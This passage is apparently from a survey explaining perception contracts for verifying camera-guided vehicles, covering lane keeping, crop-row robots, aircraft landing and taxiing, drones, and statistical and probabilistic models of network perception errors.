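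The largest error bound that works at every position and in both directions is therefore 2 m. A verifier using this single bound would reject a network that errs by 3 m in the middle of the lane, where that error is harmless.

Staying in the lane is also a weak requirement. If the estimate is always 2 m too far right, the car drifts to the left edge and stays there, which the contract allows. An engineer may instead require that the car never moves further from the centre, so |y′| ≤ |y|. For a car on the left, the allowed errors then run from −y to 3y. A compromise is to let the car move freely within 1 m of the centre and apply the strict rule only outside that band.

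| True offset to the left | Errors allowed: stay in lane | Errors allowed: never further out | Errors allowed: strict rule only beyond 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −4 to 4 m | exactly 0 | −2 to 2 m |
| 0.5 m | −3.5 to 4.5 m | −0.5 to 1.5 m | −1.5 to 2.5 m |
| 1 m | −3 to 5 m | −1 to 3 m | −1 to 3 m |
| 2 m | −2 to 6 m | −2 to 6 m | −2 to 6 m |

The strict rule allows no error at the centre of the lane, which is the safest place. The same problem appeared in the first experiments with a real lane-detection network.

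### Fitting safe sets around a network's errors

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, studied a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle travelling at 2.8 m/s in a 4 m lane. A widely used network called LaneNet marks the lane lines in a 512-by-256-pixel image. Further code fits curves to the marked pixels and computes the distance d from the lane centre and the difference ψ between the directions of the lane and the car. The steering angle is

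δ = ψ + arctan(0.45d / 2.8),

up to a limit of 0.61 radians, or 35 degrees.

They replaced this perception pipeline with a simple set-valued model, built as follows:

1. Divide the states up to 1.2 m from the centre and 15 degrees from the lane's direction into 40, 80 or 160 cells.
2. In each cell, use linear regression on labelled images to predict LaneNet's average estimate from the true values. This captures any bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far left.
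3. Have an optimiser search for the estimate closest to this average that would make the car break the safety requirement from some state in the cell. The allowed set is a ball around the average with a radius just below that distance.

The data determine where each ball lies, and the safety requirement, the controller and the dynamics determine its size. By construction, the system meets the safety requirement as long as the perception estimates stay inside the balls. Hsieh and colleagues call the model an approximate abstraction because some of LaneNet's estimates may fall outside them.

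They also used CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs, to check the C code for the controller and vehicle model, since code can differ from the formula it implements. For example, the code has to compute the arctangent above with a different library function to avoid division by zero. They combined this code with a function that may return any estimate in the allowed set, and CBMC confirmed that the requirement holds. Building the models took between 271 and 1,351 seconds in total, depending on the number of cells and the range of roads.

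### How many estimates fell inside

Hsieh and colleagues measured conformance by testing each cell on at least 300 simulated images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, more than 90% of the estimates in several cells fell inside the allowed set. The share was higher with smaller cells because the regression fits better and one bad state shrinks the ball over a smaller area. It was also higher when they tested only on two-lane roads.

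Around the lane centre, however, the shares were close to zero. The safety requirement was that the combined error √(d² + ψ²) must never increase from one step to the next, a two-variable version of the strict rule in the table. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the combined error stay below 1.27, the near-zero shares around the centre disappeared. Low shares remained in two corners of the grid, where the car is in danger because it is far to one side and pointing further outwards.

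The same pattern appeared with CropFollow, a system that steers a small robot between rows of crops 0.76 m apart. The robot must stay within 0.38 m of the middle to avoid hitting the plants. It must also stay within 30 degrees of the row's direction, because the network's output becomes highly inaccurate at larger angles. The simulated fields had corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. The perception network, the steering rule and the dynamics all differ from the car's, so the method applies to more than one design.

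With 300 images in a cell, we can be 90% confident that the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. At that confidence, a cell measured at 95% has a true share of at least 88.8% for images drawn in the same way. Each bound has up to a 10% chance of being wrong, so up to 16 of the 160 cells would have wrong bounds on average.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading such a share as the probability that the car is safe, because the test images may not be distributed like those the car sees on the road. The share is also computed over individual images, while the induction holds only if the estimate is allowed at every step. At the vehicle model's ten steps a second, a car in a cell with 90% conformance would receive a disallowed estimate about once a second on average. The proof no longer applies after one such estimate, although the car may still stay in its lane.

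### Learning a contract as a formula

A ball centred on the network's average estimate fits poorly when the safe range extends further on one side of that average than the other. At the left edge of the four-metre lane, every estimate from 0 to 8 m is safe. If the network's average estimate there is 1.5 m, the largest ball that contains only safe estimates runs from 0 to 3 m, which leaves out the safe estimates between 3 and 8 m.

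Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, therefore express contracts as logical formulas, which can describe more irregular shapes. A program called Perceptor learns a formula for each region of states by passing proposals between a learner and a teacher:

1. The learner starts with pairs of true values and estimates from real network outputs that preserve the invariant. It builds a decision tree that accepts all of them.
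2. The teacher, an optimisation solver, looks for any pair the tree accepts that could make the system break its invariant.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it to its examples as a pair to reject and builds a new tree. Otherwise the tree becomes the contract.

A finite set of images guides the shape of the contract, but the solver checks every pair the contract allows, including pairs that no image has produced.

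One learned contract covers the car when it is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing about 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. Its formula adds the position error in metres to the heading error in radians, counting an error as positive when the estimate puts the car nearer the centre, or turned more towards it, than it really is. If the sum is below 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees). Between 0.163 and 0.415, the contract allows the estimate only under a further condition on the true state and the estimated heading, and above 0.415 it allows no estimate. The tolerance is one-sided, as in the four-metre lane, with no limit on negative errors, which make the controller steer harder towards the centre. Astorga and colleagues doubt that anyone could have written this formula by hand.

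The experiments used 24,144 pairs for the lane-tracking vehicle and 7,733 for the crop robot. Some used the strict rule, and others used a relaxed one that lets the combined error grow as long as it stays below 1. The learner received either the perception errors alone or the true values and estimates separately. The second format allows the tolerance to vary within a region.

| System and rule | Input to the learner | Contracts found where all images were safe | Contracts found where some images were unsafe |
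|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s, strict | errors only | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, strict | true values and estimates | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, relaxed | errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, relaxed | true values and estimates | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5–3.0 m/s, relaxed | errors only | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5–3.0 m/s, relaxed | true values and estimates | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
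| Crop robot, relaxed | errors only | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Crop robot, relaxed | true values and estimates | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

The paper's text also reports success in all 30 safe regions for the car at constant speed, with both true values and estimates, but two of its tables imply success in only 26.

In the regions in the last column, the network had already produced estimates that break the invariant. A correct contract has to reject those estimates, so the network violates it. In some images, the car is near the lane's edge and facing outwards, and the estimation error leads the controller to drive it off the road. A contract for such a region describes what perception would have to achieve. The safety argument for the whole car works only if the car can't reach these regions or someone improves the network.

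The solver also leaves a gap in the proof. It approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so it sometimes returns a counterexample that the contract already excludes. When it returned only counterexamples of this kind, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had technically not proved it safe. So even correctness, the half of the argument that needs no images, is not fully proved for every contract in the table.

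### How the learned contracts did on new drives

Astorga and colleagues tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, with at least 400 pairs per drive. Under the relaxed rule at constant speed, the contracts classified 99.9% of pairs correctly in the regions where all training images had been safe. In the other regions, they classified 80% or 89% correctly, depending on the learner's input.

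These figures measure how often a contract classifies an estimate correctly, either by accepting a safe one or by rejecting an unsafe one. They differ from conformance rates because a correct rejection still means that the car received an estimate that could endanger it. The difference is small in regions where nearly all estimates are safe, but in the other regions a high score can accompany poor conformance.

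On evenly spread test positions, formulas that used only errors scored an average of 99.9% in the safe regions, compared with 96.4% for the balls of Hsieh and colleagues. In the worst safe region, the formulas scored 99.0% and the balls 71.4%. The formulas took 94 seconds per region to learn, and the balls took 5 seconds.

### A specification for testing

The main objection to both methods is that they prove only the easier half, which concerns the controller and the dynamics. What worries people about camera-guided cars is the perception network, and the evidence for its reliability is still a finite set of images, mostly from a simulator.

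More images help only up to a point. Li, Yang and colleagues use a standard inequality to calculate how many independent samples bring the measured conformance to within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

This gives about 34,500 samples for a margin of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, and about 3.5 million for a margin of a tenth of a point. The result also applies only while the deployed system encounters states and surroundings distributed like those in the sample, a limitation the same researchers list first.

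Astorga and colleagues accept that the specification problem rules out a proof of conformance, but they argue that a contract gives testers a specification to test against. Suppose a network estimates that a car is 0.8 m further right than it is. Without a contract, a tester can record the error but has no principled way to call it a pass or a failure. Under the strict rule in the table, the same error passes when the car is 1 m left of the centre and fails when it is 0.5 m left.

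Checking only whether the car stays in its lane as it drives can miss perception errors that happen to do no harm. In one of the paper's images, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road and pointing towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the controller acts as if the car were in the left one and holds its heading when it should steer right. This error would break the invariant at higher speed but not at low speed, where a test that checks only the invariant would pass. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed because it allows only estimates that are safe in every system state consistent with the true position.

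This reply is convincing about testing, because the contract lets engineers test the network separately from the car, count meaningful failures, and give automated searches for bad images a definite target. The overall guarantee is still just as conditional. As with the braking car, the check needs the true position, so it works only in a simulator or on a track with extra sensors.

A learned contract can also reject a safe network. Perceptor fits each formula to one network's outputs, and the formula may leave out some safe estimates. A retrained network with a different bias might violate the formula and still keep the car in its lane. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids this by deriving the weakest assumption about perception that still guarantees safety, without using the network. For the four-metre lane, this assumption is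 y − 4 ≤ w ≤ y + 4. Astorga and colleagues object that for realistic dynamics the full set of safe pairs may be too complicated to write in any simple logic. Fitting to data is a way to choose which part of that set to describe.

### What happens when conformance fails

Miao and colleagues directly measured the effect of a failed condition. While the car is driving, their method uses a contract in reverse to compute the set of true states that could have produced an estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. For instance, if the contract allows errors of up to half a metre, an estimate of 1 m left means that the car is between 0.5 and 1.5 m left, and the controller steers as if it were at 1.5 m. They prove that, with this correction, the car stays in its invariant set as long as perception conforms to the contract.

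In practice they learned these sets from about 5,000 examples, so conformance was again an empirical question. They ran 54 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, combining three tracks, six weather settings and three controllers. With the simulator's true values, all 54 ended safely. With LaneNet and a vehicle detector, 45 runs, all those in the five bad-weather settings, ended in a collision or outside the lane. With the correction, 33 of these ended safely, and the runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

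In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state was outside the computed set at some point, so the theorem no longer applied. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, which suggests that the condition sometimes failed in successful runs too. The effect of a failure seems to have depended on the controller. The three steering rules were tested on the same tracks and in the same weather, but nine of the 12 losses occurred with one rule and none with the simplest.

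Engineers can also keep the faulty perception and redesign the controller around it. Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia did this in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), a forerunner of these methods. Their program fits a simple model of perception errors to simulated drives, chooses controller settings that are safe for that model, and then searches the simulator for crashes. It refits the model with any crashes it finds and repeats the process. In one task, a car had to brake for traffic cones around a broken-down vehicle. The second round of searching found only a few crashes, all involving a vehicle similar in colour to the cones, and the third found none. Finding no crashes does not prove that the controller is safe, but the designers learned something specific about their detector from the second-round crashes.

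### Stronger evidence for conformance

Errors at successive moments of a drive are related, so a count of single images gives little information about a whole drive. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each complete run as one sample. It divides the track of a tenth-scale racing car into regions and sets a separate error limit for each, because the car's laser-based perception is much worse near a corner. It chooses the limits so that, with at least 95% probability, the errors in a new run stay within all of them from start to finish. Given those limits, a verifier showed that the car keeps about 21 cm from the walls.

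In 2,000 further runs, 97.5% stayed within the limits throughout. This is much closer to what the induction requires than a per-image share, although each run lasted only five seconds and the result applies only to new runs that start from the same distribution of positions. Such dependence on data remains common. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for designing camera-based controllers, offers hard safety guarantees only if the error bound it calibrates on data is a true upper bound.

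For a known scene, it may be possible to prove that a network meets its contract instead of testing it on samples. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) works with scenes reconstructed from photographs as hundreds of thousands of soft coloured blobs. It computes interval images, as Habeeb and colleagues did for scenes of coloured triangles, but also lets the camera turn. A verifier could then check whether the network's estimates stay within the contract for every image inside those intervals. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) instead starts from one camera image of a target whose shape is known exactly, and computes formal bounds on the camera's position and orientation.

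Applied to lane keeping, such methods would make it possible to prove conformance, but only for one reconstructed stretch of road. Someone would still have to check that the reconstruction matches the real road, and check again after the road is repainted. Crop-row following would require more frequent checks, because a cornfield's appearance changes every week.

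## Automated landing: contracts that depend on light and weather

A perception contract has to allow for the errors a network makes in every condition on the engineers' list, so one bad condition can make the proof fail. In the example of the four-metre lane, a car 1 m left of the centre must never move further out, which allows errors from −1 to 3 m. If the network errs by up to 0.5 m at noon and up to 1.5 m against a low sun, a contract for both conditions has to allow errors of up to 1.5 m in either direction. Its correctness proof fails because an error of −1.5 m is outside the allowed range, although the car would be safe at noon.

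Engineers can improve the network, or they can exclude low sun from the allowed conditions and prove safety for the rest. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues automate the second option. Their program returns a contract and the conditions in which it holds, so the safety analysis produces the operational design domain.

### Fitting a contract and dropping conditions

The program needs a set of starting states, a range of conditions, a safety requirement that may change over time, and one nominal condition in which the system works from at least one starting state. It then proceeds in rounds:

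1. Fit a contract. The program samples states and conditions and runs the perception software on the resulting images. One regression predicts the average estimate for each true state. Another sets a radius around that average so that a chosen share of the sampled estimates, say 91%, falls inside.
2. Compute the reachable states. The program works out where the vehicle could be at each moment if perception returned any estimate that the contract allows.
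3. Compare them with the requirement. If the reachable set always stays inside the required region, these starting states pass. If it lies entirely outside at some moment, the program stops and reports a counterexample.
4. Refine. If the reachable set lies partly outside, the program splits the starting states into two groups, drops conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, fits a new contract to the rest and returns to step 2.

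Splitting the starting states makes the reachable sets tighter, while dropping conditions narrows the contract. The program doesn't recheck starting states that have already passed, so the result depends on each new contract lying inside the previous one. In a separate test with zero, three and six rounds of dropping, the contracts were nested.

Li, Yang and colleagues prove that the program always finishes with a correct answer under three assumptions: the system meets or breaks the requirement by some margin, the contract narrows towards the network's actual estimates as the conditions narrow, and perception always conforms to the contract. A contract fitted to 91% of the samples does not satisfy the third assumption, so both a pass and a counterexample still depend on conformance.

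The researchers use the sampling inequality from the lane-keeping work to bound the true conformance rate. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but here the same samples determine the radius. With tens of thousands of samples, the distortion is probably small, and computing the bound on a fresh sample would remove it.

### A runway approach and a drone course

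The landing system guides a simulated aircraft down a 3-degree slope at 10 m/s, starting 2.3 km away and 120 m up. A network called U-Net marks specific points of the runway in the camera image. Geometry software then computes the aircraft's position and orientation from the known locations of those points on the ground. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, and it must abandon the approach if it leaves them.

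The other system is a drone that flies through a sequence of gates inside a pipe-shaped safe region. Its simulator, a neural model of the researchers' laboratory, renders realistic images from any position. The drone estimates its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the position and gives more weight to those that match the latest image.

| | Landing aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
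| Numbers in the state | 6 | 12 |
| Numbers estimated by the perception system | 5 | 4 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, sun angle | ambient light, fog |
| Conformance required | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the conditions kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the conditions dropped | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

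The last two rows suggest that the program drops mostly the right conditions. They are weaker evidence that landing is safe in the remaining conditions, because 30 successes in a row do not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% at 95% confidence.

The induction behind the proof requires every estimate to fall within the contract, but about 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the landing flights fell outside it, or around 14 per flight. Even so, only one flight left the computed reachable set, and it still met the requirement. Isolated misses evidently do little harm to a slow aircraft whose next estimate is usually good, but the proof does not establish this.

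The drone's required conformance is only 70% because its perception is very sensitive. A particle filter also uses past images, so its estimate depends on the route as well as the current state. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path. Their contract describes the filter's errors only on that path, so a different course through the same gates would need new samples.

When the aircraft's starting height could range from 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the program returned a set of starting states and conditions from which, by its analysis, the aircraft could not meet the requirement. All 30 simulated flights from that set violated the requirement.

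Quanta Magazine's January 2024 article *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the group's strategy was already helping to land drones on aircraft carriers and that Boeing planned to test it on an experimental aircraft that year. The article credits the group with proving the safety of landing systems. The 2023 result is narrower because the proof assumes that estimates satisfy a contract, which about one in 13 sampled estimates violates.

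### Why a low sun can be worse than a dim sky

The landing study varied ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, with 1.0 as the nominal level, and the sun's angle from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees). The program dropped many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also dropped a region near the nominal level, with ambient light between 0.95 and 1.1 and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles, perception worked reliably with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

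An engineer who sets a separate range for each condition would probably miss this. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset for vision-based landing, gives an example of a handwritten domain. It covers approaches from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, with a sideways angle of up to 3 degrees and a descent angle between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The domain also includes the time of day and the weather. Such limits are easy to read and check, but no pair of separate ranges for ambient light and sun angle can exclude the glare patch without also excluding harmless conditions.

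The derived domain has its own drawback because it holds for only one combination of network, controller and requirement. If engineers retrain the network on images with glare, they have to run the analysis again, and the patch may move or disappear.

### How much error still lets the aircraft converge

An aircraft that has drifted off its path must return to it as well as stay inside a region. Engineers prove that it will return with a Lyapunov function V, a quantity that is small near the path and keeps falling until the aircraft gets there. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds contracts around this idea. Conformance is the same as before, but correctness now means that V falls for every estimate the contract allows.

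A vehicle with only a sideways offset y from its path shows how much error this permits. Let the controller steer back at a speed proportional to the estimated offset ŷ, so that dy/dt = −kŷ with k positive, and let V = y²/2. Then

dV/dt = y · dy/dt = −k y ŷ.

V falls whenever y and ŷ have the same sign, meaning the estimate places the vehicle on the correct side of the path. If the vehicle is 5 m left of the path, V still falls when the estimate is almost 5 m too far right. At 1 m left, the estimate must be less than 1 m too far right, and on the path any error pushes the vehicle away. If errors can reach 3 m, the proof shows only that the vehicle comes within 3 m of the path.

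Convergence proofs of this kind therefore need a target region around the path. Li, Ji and colleagues based theirs for the landing aircraft, a region of 3.6 m, on a US aviation standard. Their V is half the squared distance from the moving reference position, plus a term for orientation, so the target is V ≤ 3.6²/2 = 6.48. Onboard sensors such as gyroscopes measure orientation directly, and the camera supplies only the position.

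The program divides the states of interest into a fine grid. In each cell, CROWN, a predecessor of the α,β-CROWN verifier, computes the fastest rate at which V could rise under any allowed estimate. If V might not fall in some cell outside the target, the program drops conditions, fits a new contract and checks again. The conditions that remain when every cell passes form the operational design domain.

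Li, Ji and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images:

- Rendered scenes from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in 2023.
- Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1 and a snow level from 0 to 0.4. The nominal condition was the unaltered image, with full light and no snow.

The program found a contract and a domain for both. The Google Earth test is a step towards real airports, but the light and snow levels are still adjustable settings. A snow level of 0.4, for example, has no obvious counterpart in a weather report.

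Convergence also guarantees little about timing. The researchers require V to fall by at least 0.001 per second outside the target. An aircraft that starts 10 m from its reference position has V = 50, and the whole approach takes about 230 seconds. At the required minimum rate, V would drop by only 0.23 in that time, leaving the aircraft 9.98 m off at the runway. It probably converges far faster than that, but engineers would have to prove a faster rate before relying on it. The shrinking boxes of the 2023 study handle timing better because they specify where the aircraft must be at each moment.

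To stay within either domain, an aircraft has to determine the conditions around it. It can calculate the sun's angle from the time, the date and the runway's direction, and measure brightness with a light sensor calibrated to the simulator's scale. The contract covers changes within the domain during a flight, since it contains the estimates for every condition there. However, the domains that Li, Ji and colleagues found are not convex, so the light can pass through an excluded combination between two permitted ones. A cloud moving off the sun could cause this within seconds, so one check before the approach isn't enough.

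### Working back from the estimate

An ordinary contract needs the true state as its input, which a vehicle in operation doesn't have. The inverse perception contract in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) instead takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability.

The set is an ellipsoid that a small network computes from the vehicle's state and the estimate. Training penalises the network when the true value lies outside the ellipsoid. It also penalises volume, because an ellipsoid as large as the room would always contain the true value but be useless. The network learned from 5,000 examples, and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, evaluates it in about 3 milliseconds.

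Sun and colleagues tested it on a real quadcopter, 36 cm across, in a room of 6 by 6 m. A motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's own position, but it had to find the landing pad by camera, from a printed marker. It had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high at the pad. The control program works as follows:

1. Take a picture and compute the ellipsoid for the pad's position.
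2. If the ellipsoid fits inside a box of the required size, fly there and switch off the motors.
3. Otherwise fly towards the ellipsoid's centre, stop at its surface to avoid hitting the pad, and take another picture.

With the ellipsoids, the quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials. A baseline that relied on its first estimate failed in 9 of 10. Much of the gain came from taking another picture closer to the pad, so a fixed rule to stop and take another picture might have achieved part of it. The method also does not guarantee that the next picture will be better.

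Sun and colleagues prove a bound on how often the ellipsoid misses the true value. Unlike the inequality used for the landing contracts, it accounts for fitting and measuring on the same data, through the term

(12L/α) · √(p/N),

where p is the number of parameters in the network, N the number of examples, L a measure of how sharply the result reacts to the parameters, and α a training setting. The network has roughly 11,000 parameters, so the square root is about 1.5. Unless L/α is below about 0.06, this term alone exceeds 1, and the bound no longer limits the error rate at all. The practical case therefore depends on the test flights.

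Sun and colleagues used those flights to test what happens when conditions change. Most of the perception error came from the camera image lagging behind the motion-capture reading. They lengthened this lag by raising the number of buffered images from one, the setting used in training, to five. With each added image, the share of ellipsoids that missed the pad rose, from 0.19% to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%.

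The network could not detect the longer lag because its inputs, the quadcopter's state and the estimated position, don't show how old the image is. It therefore kept returning ellipsoids that suited the shorter lag. Fog or glare would cause the same problem whenever a degraded image yields an ordinary-looking estimate.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to a system that guides aircraft on taxiways. Its shield permits an action only if the action is safe for every state in a predicted set, which contains the true state with a probability the user chooses. Like the lane-keeping conformance rates, that probability applies to each observation separately, not to a whole journey.

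### Choosing the riskiest possibility in rain and fog

The correction method of Miao and colleagues, which rescued 33 of 45 unsafe drives in simulated bad weather, also works backwards from an estimate. If M(s) is the set of estimates that the contract allows in state s, the possible true states behind an estimate y are

M⁻¹(y) = {s : y ∈ M(s)}.

The cruise controller acts on the riskiest of these states. A state's risk score rises as the car gets closer to the lane's edge or the vehicle ahead, or as the car turns away from the lane's direction.

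The safety proof requires the score to rank states so that any command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. Distance to the vehicle ahead naturally meets this requirement, because braking that suffices at 10 m also suffices at 20 m.

It can fail for the position in the lane, because the left and right edges are equally risky but require opposite steering. Suppose the car in the four-metre lane could be anywhere from 2 m left of the centre to 1.2 m right of it. The method picks the left edge, so the controller moves the car 1 m to the right. If the car was actually 1.2 m right of the centre, it ends up 2.2 m from the centre and out of its lane. The method works when the uncertainty is small compared with the lane, but the uncertainty can be large in heavy fog. Miao and colleagues tuned the weights in their score by trial and error to satisfy the property, so the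 theorem depends on those weights as well as on conformance.

A Bayesian neural network learned these sets from three hours of driving in 20 weather settings. It draws slightly different weights each time it runs, so repeated runs on the same estimate give a range of possible states. The method picks the riskiest of them.

The weather's severity was a poor guide to whether the correction would work. The method rescued 5, 8, 5, 6 and 9 of the nine drives in each setting, ordered from the heaviest rain and fog to the lightest. Seven of the 12 drives it lost were on the left-hand curve. There is only one result per combination, so some of this may be chance. Still, a rule such as "do not use the system above this level of fog" would have excluded the setting with eight rescues and kept others with five or six.

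The car would have trouble recognising these conditions by itself. The correcting network takes three numbers as input: the heading, the offset from the lane centre and the distance to the vehicle ahead. During training it also learns to predict the weather from them, but the researchers discard that output in operation. The network can hardly detect fog from three plausible numbers. In one example scene, the detector misses the vehicle ahead, so there is no distance estimate to correct.

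### Noticing that conditions have changed

All these methods need a separate check on the conditions themselves. Dario and colleagues, whose runway monitors rejected too many good images, distinguish three things that such a check can look for:

- Operating conditions outside the declared domain, such as a steeper approach or thicker fog than the designers intended.
- Images unlike the training data, even though the declared conditions hold.
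- Images on which this particular network fails, however familiar they look.

A domain derived from a contract helps most with operating conditions, because it specifies which combinations of light and weather engineers should measure. It also accounts for the network's own failures, since the program drops conditions in which the estimates are poor. A monitor that checked only brightness would accept the glare patch.

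The contract doesn't help with conditions that nobody listed. The landing domain has two axes, and a wet runway, worn markings or an insect on the lens changes neither coordinate. Li, Yang and colleagues call for methods to detect when the data in operation no longer resemble the data behind the contract. The controller in *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) computes how uncertain perception is about a measurement unlike its training data and adapts to that uncertainty. It needs no list of weather conditions, but it depends on how well the uncertainty calculation detects unfamiliar images.

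Unlike a car on a motorway, an aircraft can break off an approach and try again, but only if the problem is detected in time. The software can detect that the runway points are missing if glare hides them completely. But if glare only shifts the points, the aircraft computes a plausible but wrong position, and a check that compares this position with the required boxes may not catch the error. An independent sensor such as a radar altimeter could reveal an error in height, but not a sideways one.

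## Runway taxiing and a mountain car: probabilities in place of error bounds

Perception contracts with fixed limits work only if the network never makes a large error at a bad moment, and most networks occasionally do. For example, the test set for Boeing's original TaxiNet network contains 1,972 images in which the aircraft points to the right of the taxiway's direction, and the network classed 211 of them, about one in nine, as pointing left. The controller may respond by turning further right. Engineers can't prove a contract correct if it allows this error, and the network violates any contract that forbids it.

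A probabilistic model instead records how often each error occurs and uses this to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. Designers can compare this probability with a target or with another design's, even when absolute safety is impossible to prove. But unlike a fixed bound, the calculation requires an assumption about how the errors in successive images are related.

### A table of errors in place of the camera

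Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network with tables of error frequencies. They divided the aircraft's sideways position into five bands and its heading into three, then counted how often TaxiNet confused them on 11,108 images from Boeing. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
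|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A second table covers position, where the network chose the correct band 62.4% of the time. The researchers combined both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The program PRISM then computes the probability of reaching a failure state, in which the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from the taxiway's direction.

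When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, combining the two tables with the controller's rules gives a 61% chance that it holds its course, 27% that it wrongly turns right and 12% that it wrongly turns left. The next command corrects the heading 97% of the time after a wrong left turn, but only 76% of the time after a wrong right turn. In nearly 4% of cases after a wrong right turn, the next command turns the aircraft further right, past the 35-degree limit.

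PRISM analyses 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, and the size of the network doesn't affect this time because the model includes only the tables.

### Rejecting suspicious images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they extracted rules that link neuron values in TaxiNet's late layers to estimates wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If an image matches one of these rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images.

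The researchers publish the failure probabilities as curves, but the tables and rules in their appendix are enough to calculate them for ten steps:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the correct band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading in the correct band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Right heading mistaken for left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within ten steps | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Turns too far within ten steps | 9.6% | 4.5% |

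The guard improves accuracy by only a few percentage points but nearly halves the total chance of failure, partly because it removes more than half of the most dangerous heading errors. The comparison between the two designs is more informative than the failure probabilities themselves. Those probabilities are a poor guide to a real aircraft because, in this coarse model, a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into the next band.

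The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so the calculated probability of an abort, which takes ten rejections in a row, is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But this calculation assumes that the rejections are independent. If the guard rejects a picture because of glare, a second picture taken from the same spot a moment later will probably show the same glare.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a camera network operates in only two conditions, clear and glare. It always detects an obstacle in clear conditions and never in glare. Glare is present 1% of the time, so the network misses an obstacle in 1% of frames.

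If each frame has an independent 1% chance of glare, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. If glare lasts for the whole approach, a miss on the first frame means a miss on the other nine, so the probability is 1%. In general, if a frame with glare is followed by another with probability p, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × p⁹.

| Chance that glare continues into the next frame | Average length of glare | Chance of ten misses in a row |
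|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent frames) | 1 frame | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.002% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 0.4% |
| 100% | whole approach | 1% |

At 30 frames a second, ten frames last a third of a second, so glare that lasts that long on average is enough to raise the probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 0.4%. All four rows have the same miss rate per frame, so a table built from separate images can't distinguish between them.

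Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that images are drawn independently and that conditions stay the same over time. The test data can support the error frequencies under these assumptions, but can support the assumptions themselves only if the images come in sequences.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a two-state chain like this one to hide other vehicles from simulated driving software. They separately varied the share of time a vehicle was invisible and the average gap length, which ranged up to 10 seconds. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception in automated driving, requires an explicit formula, which may differ between operating conditions, to link errors in single frames to dangerous sequences. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming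 car can produce a wrong speed estimate and lead to a dangerous left turn.

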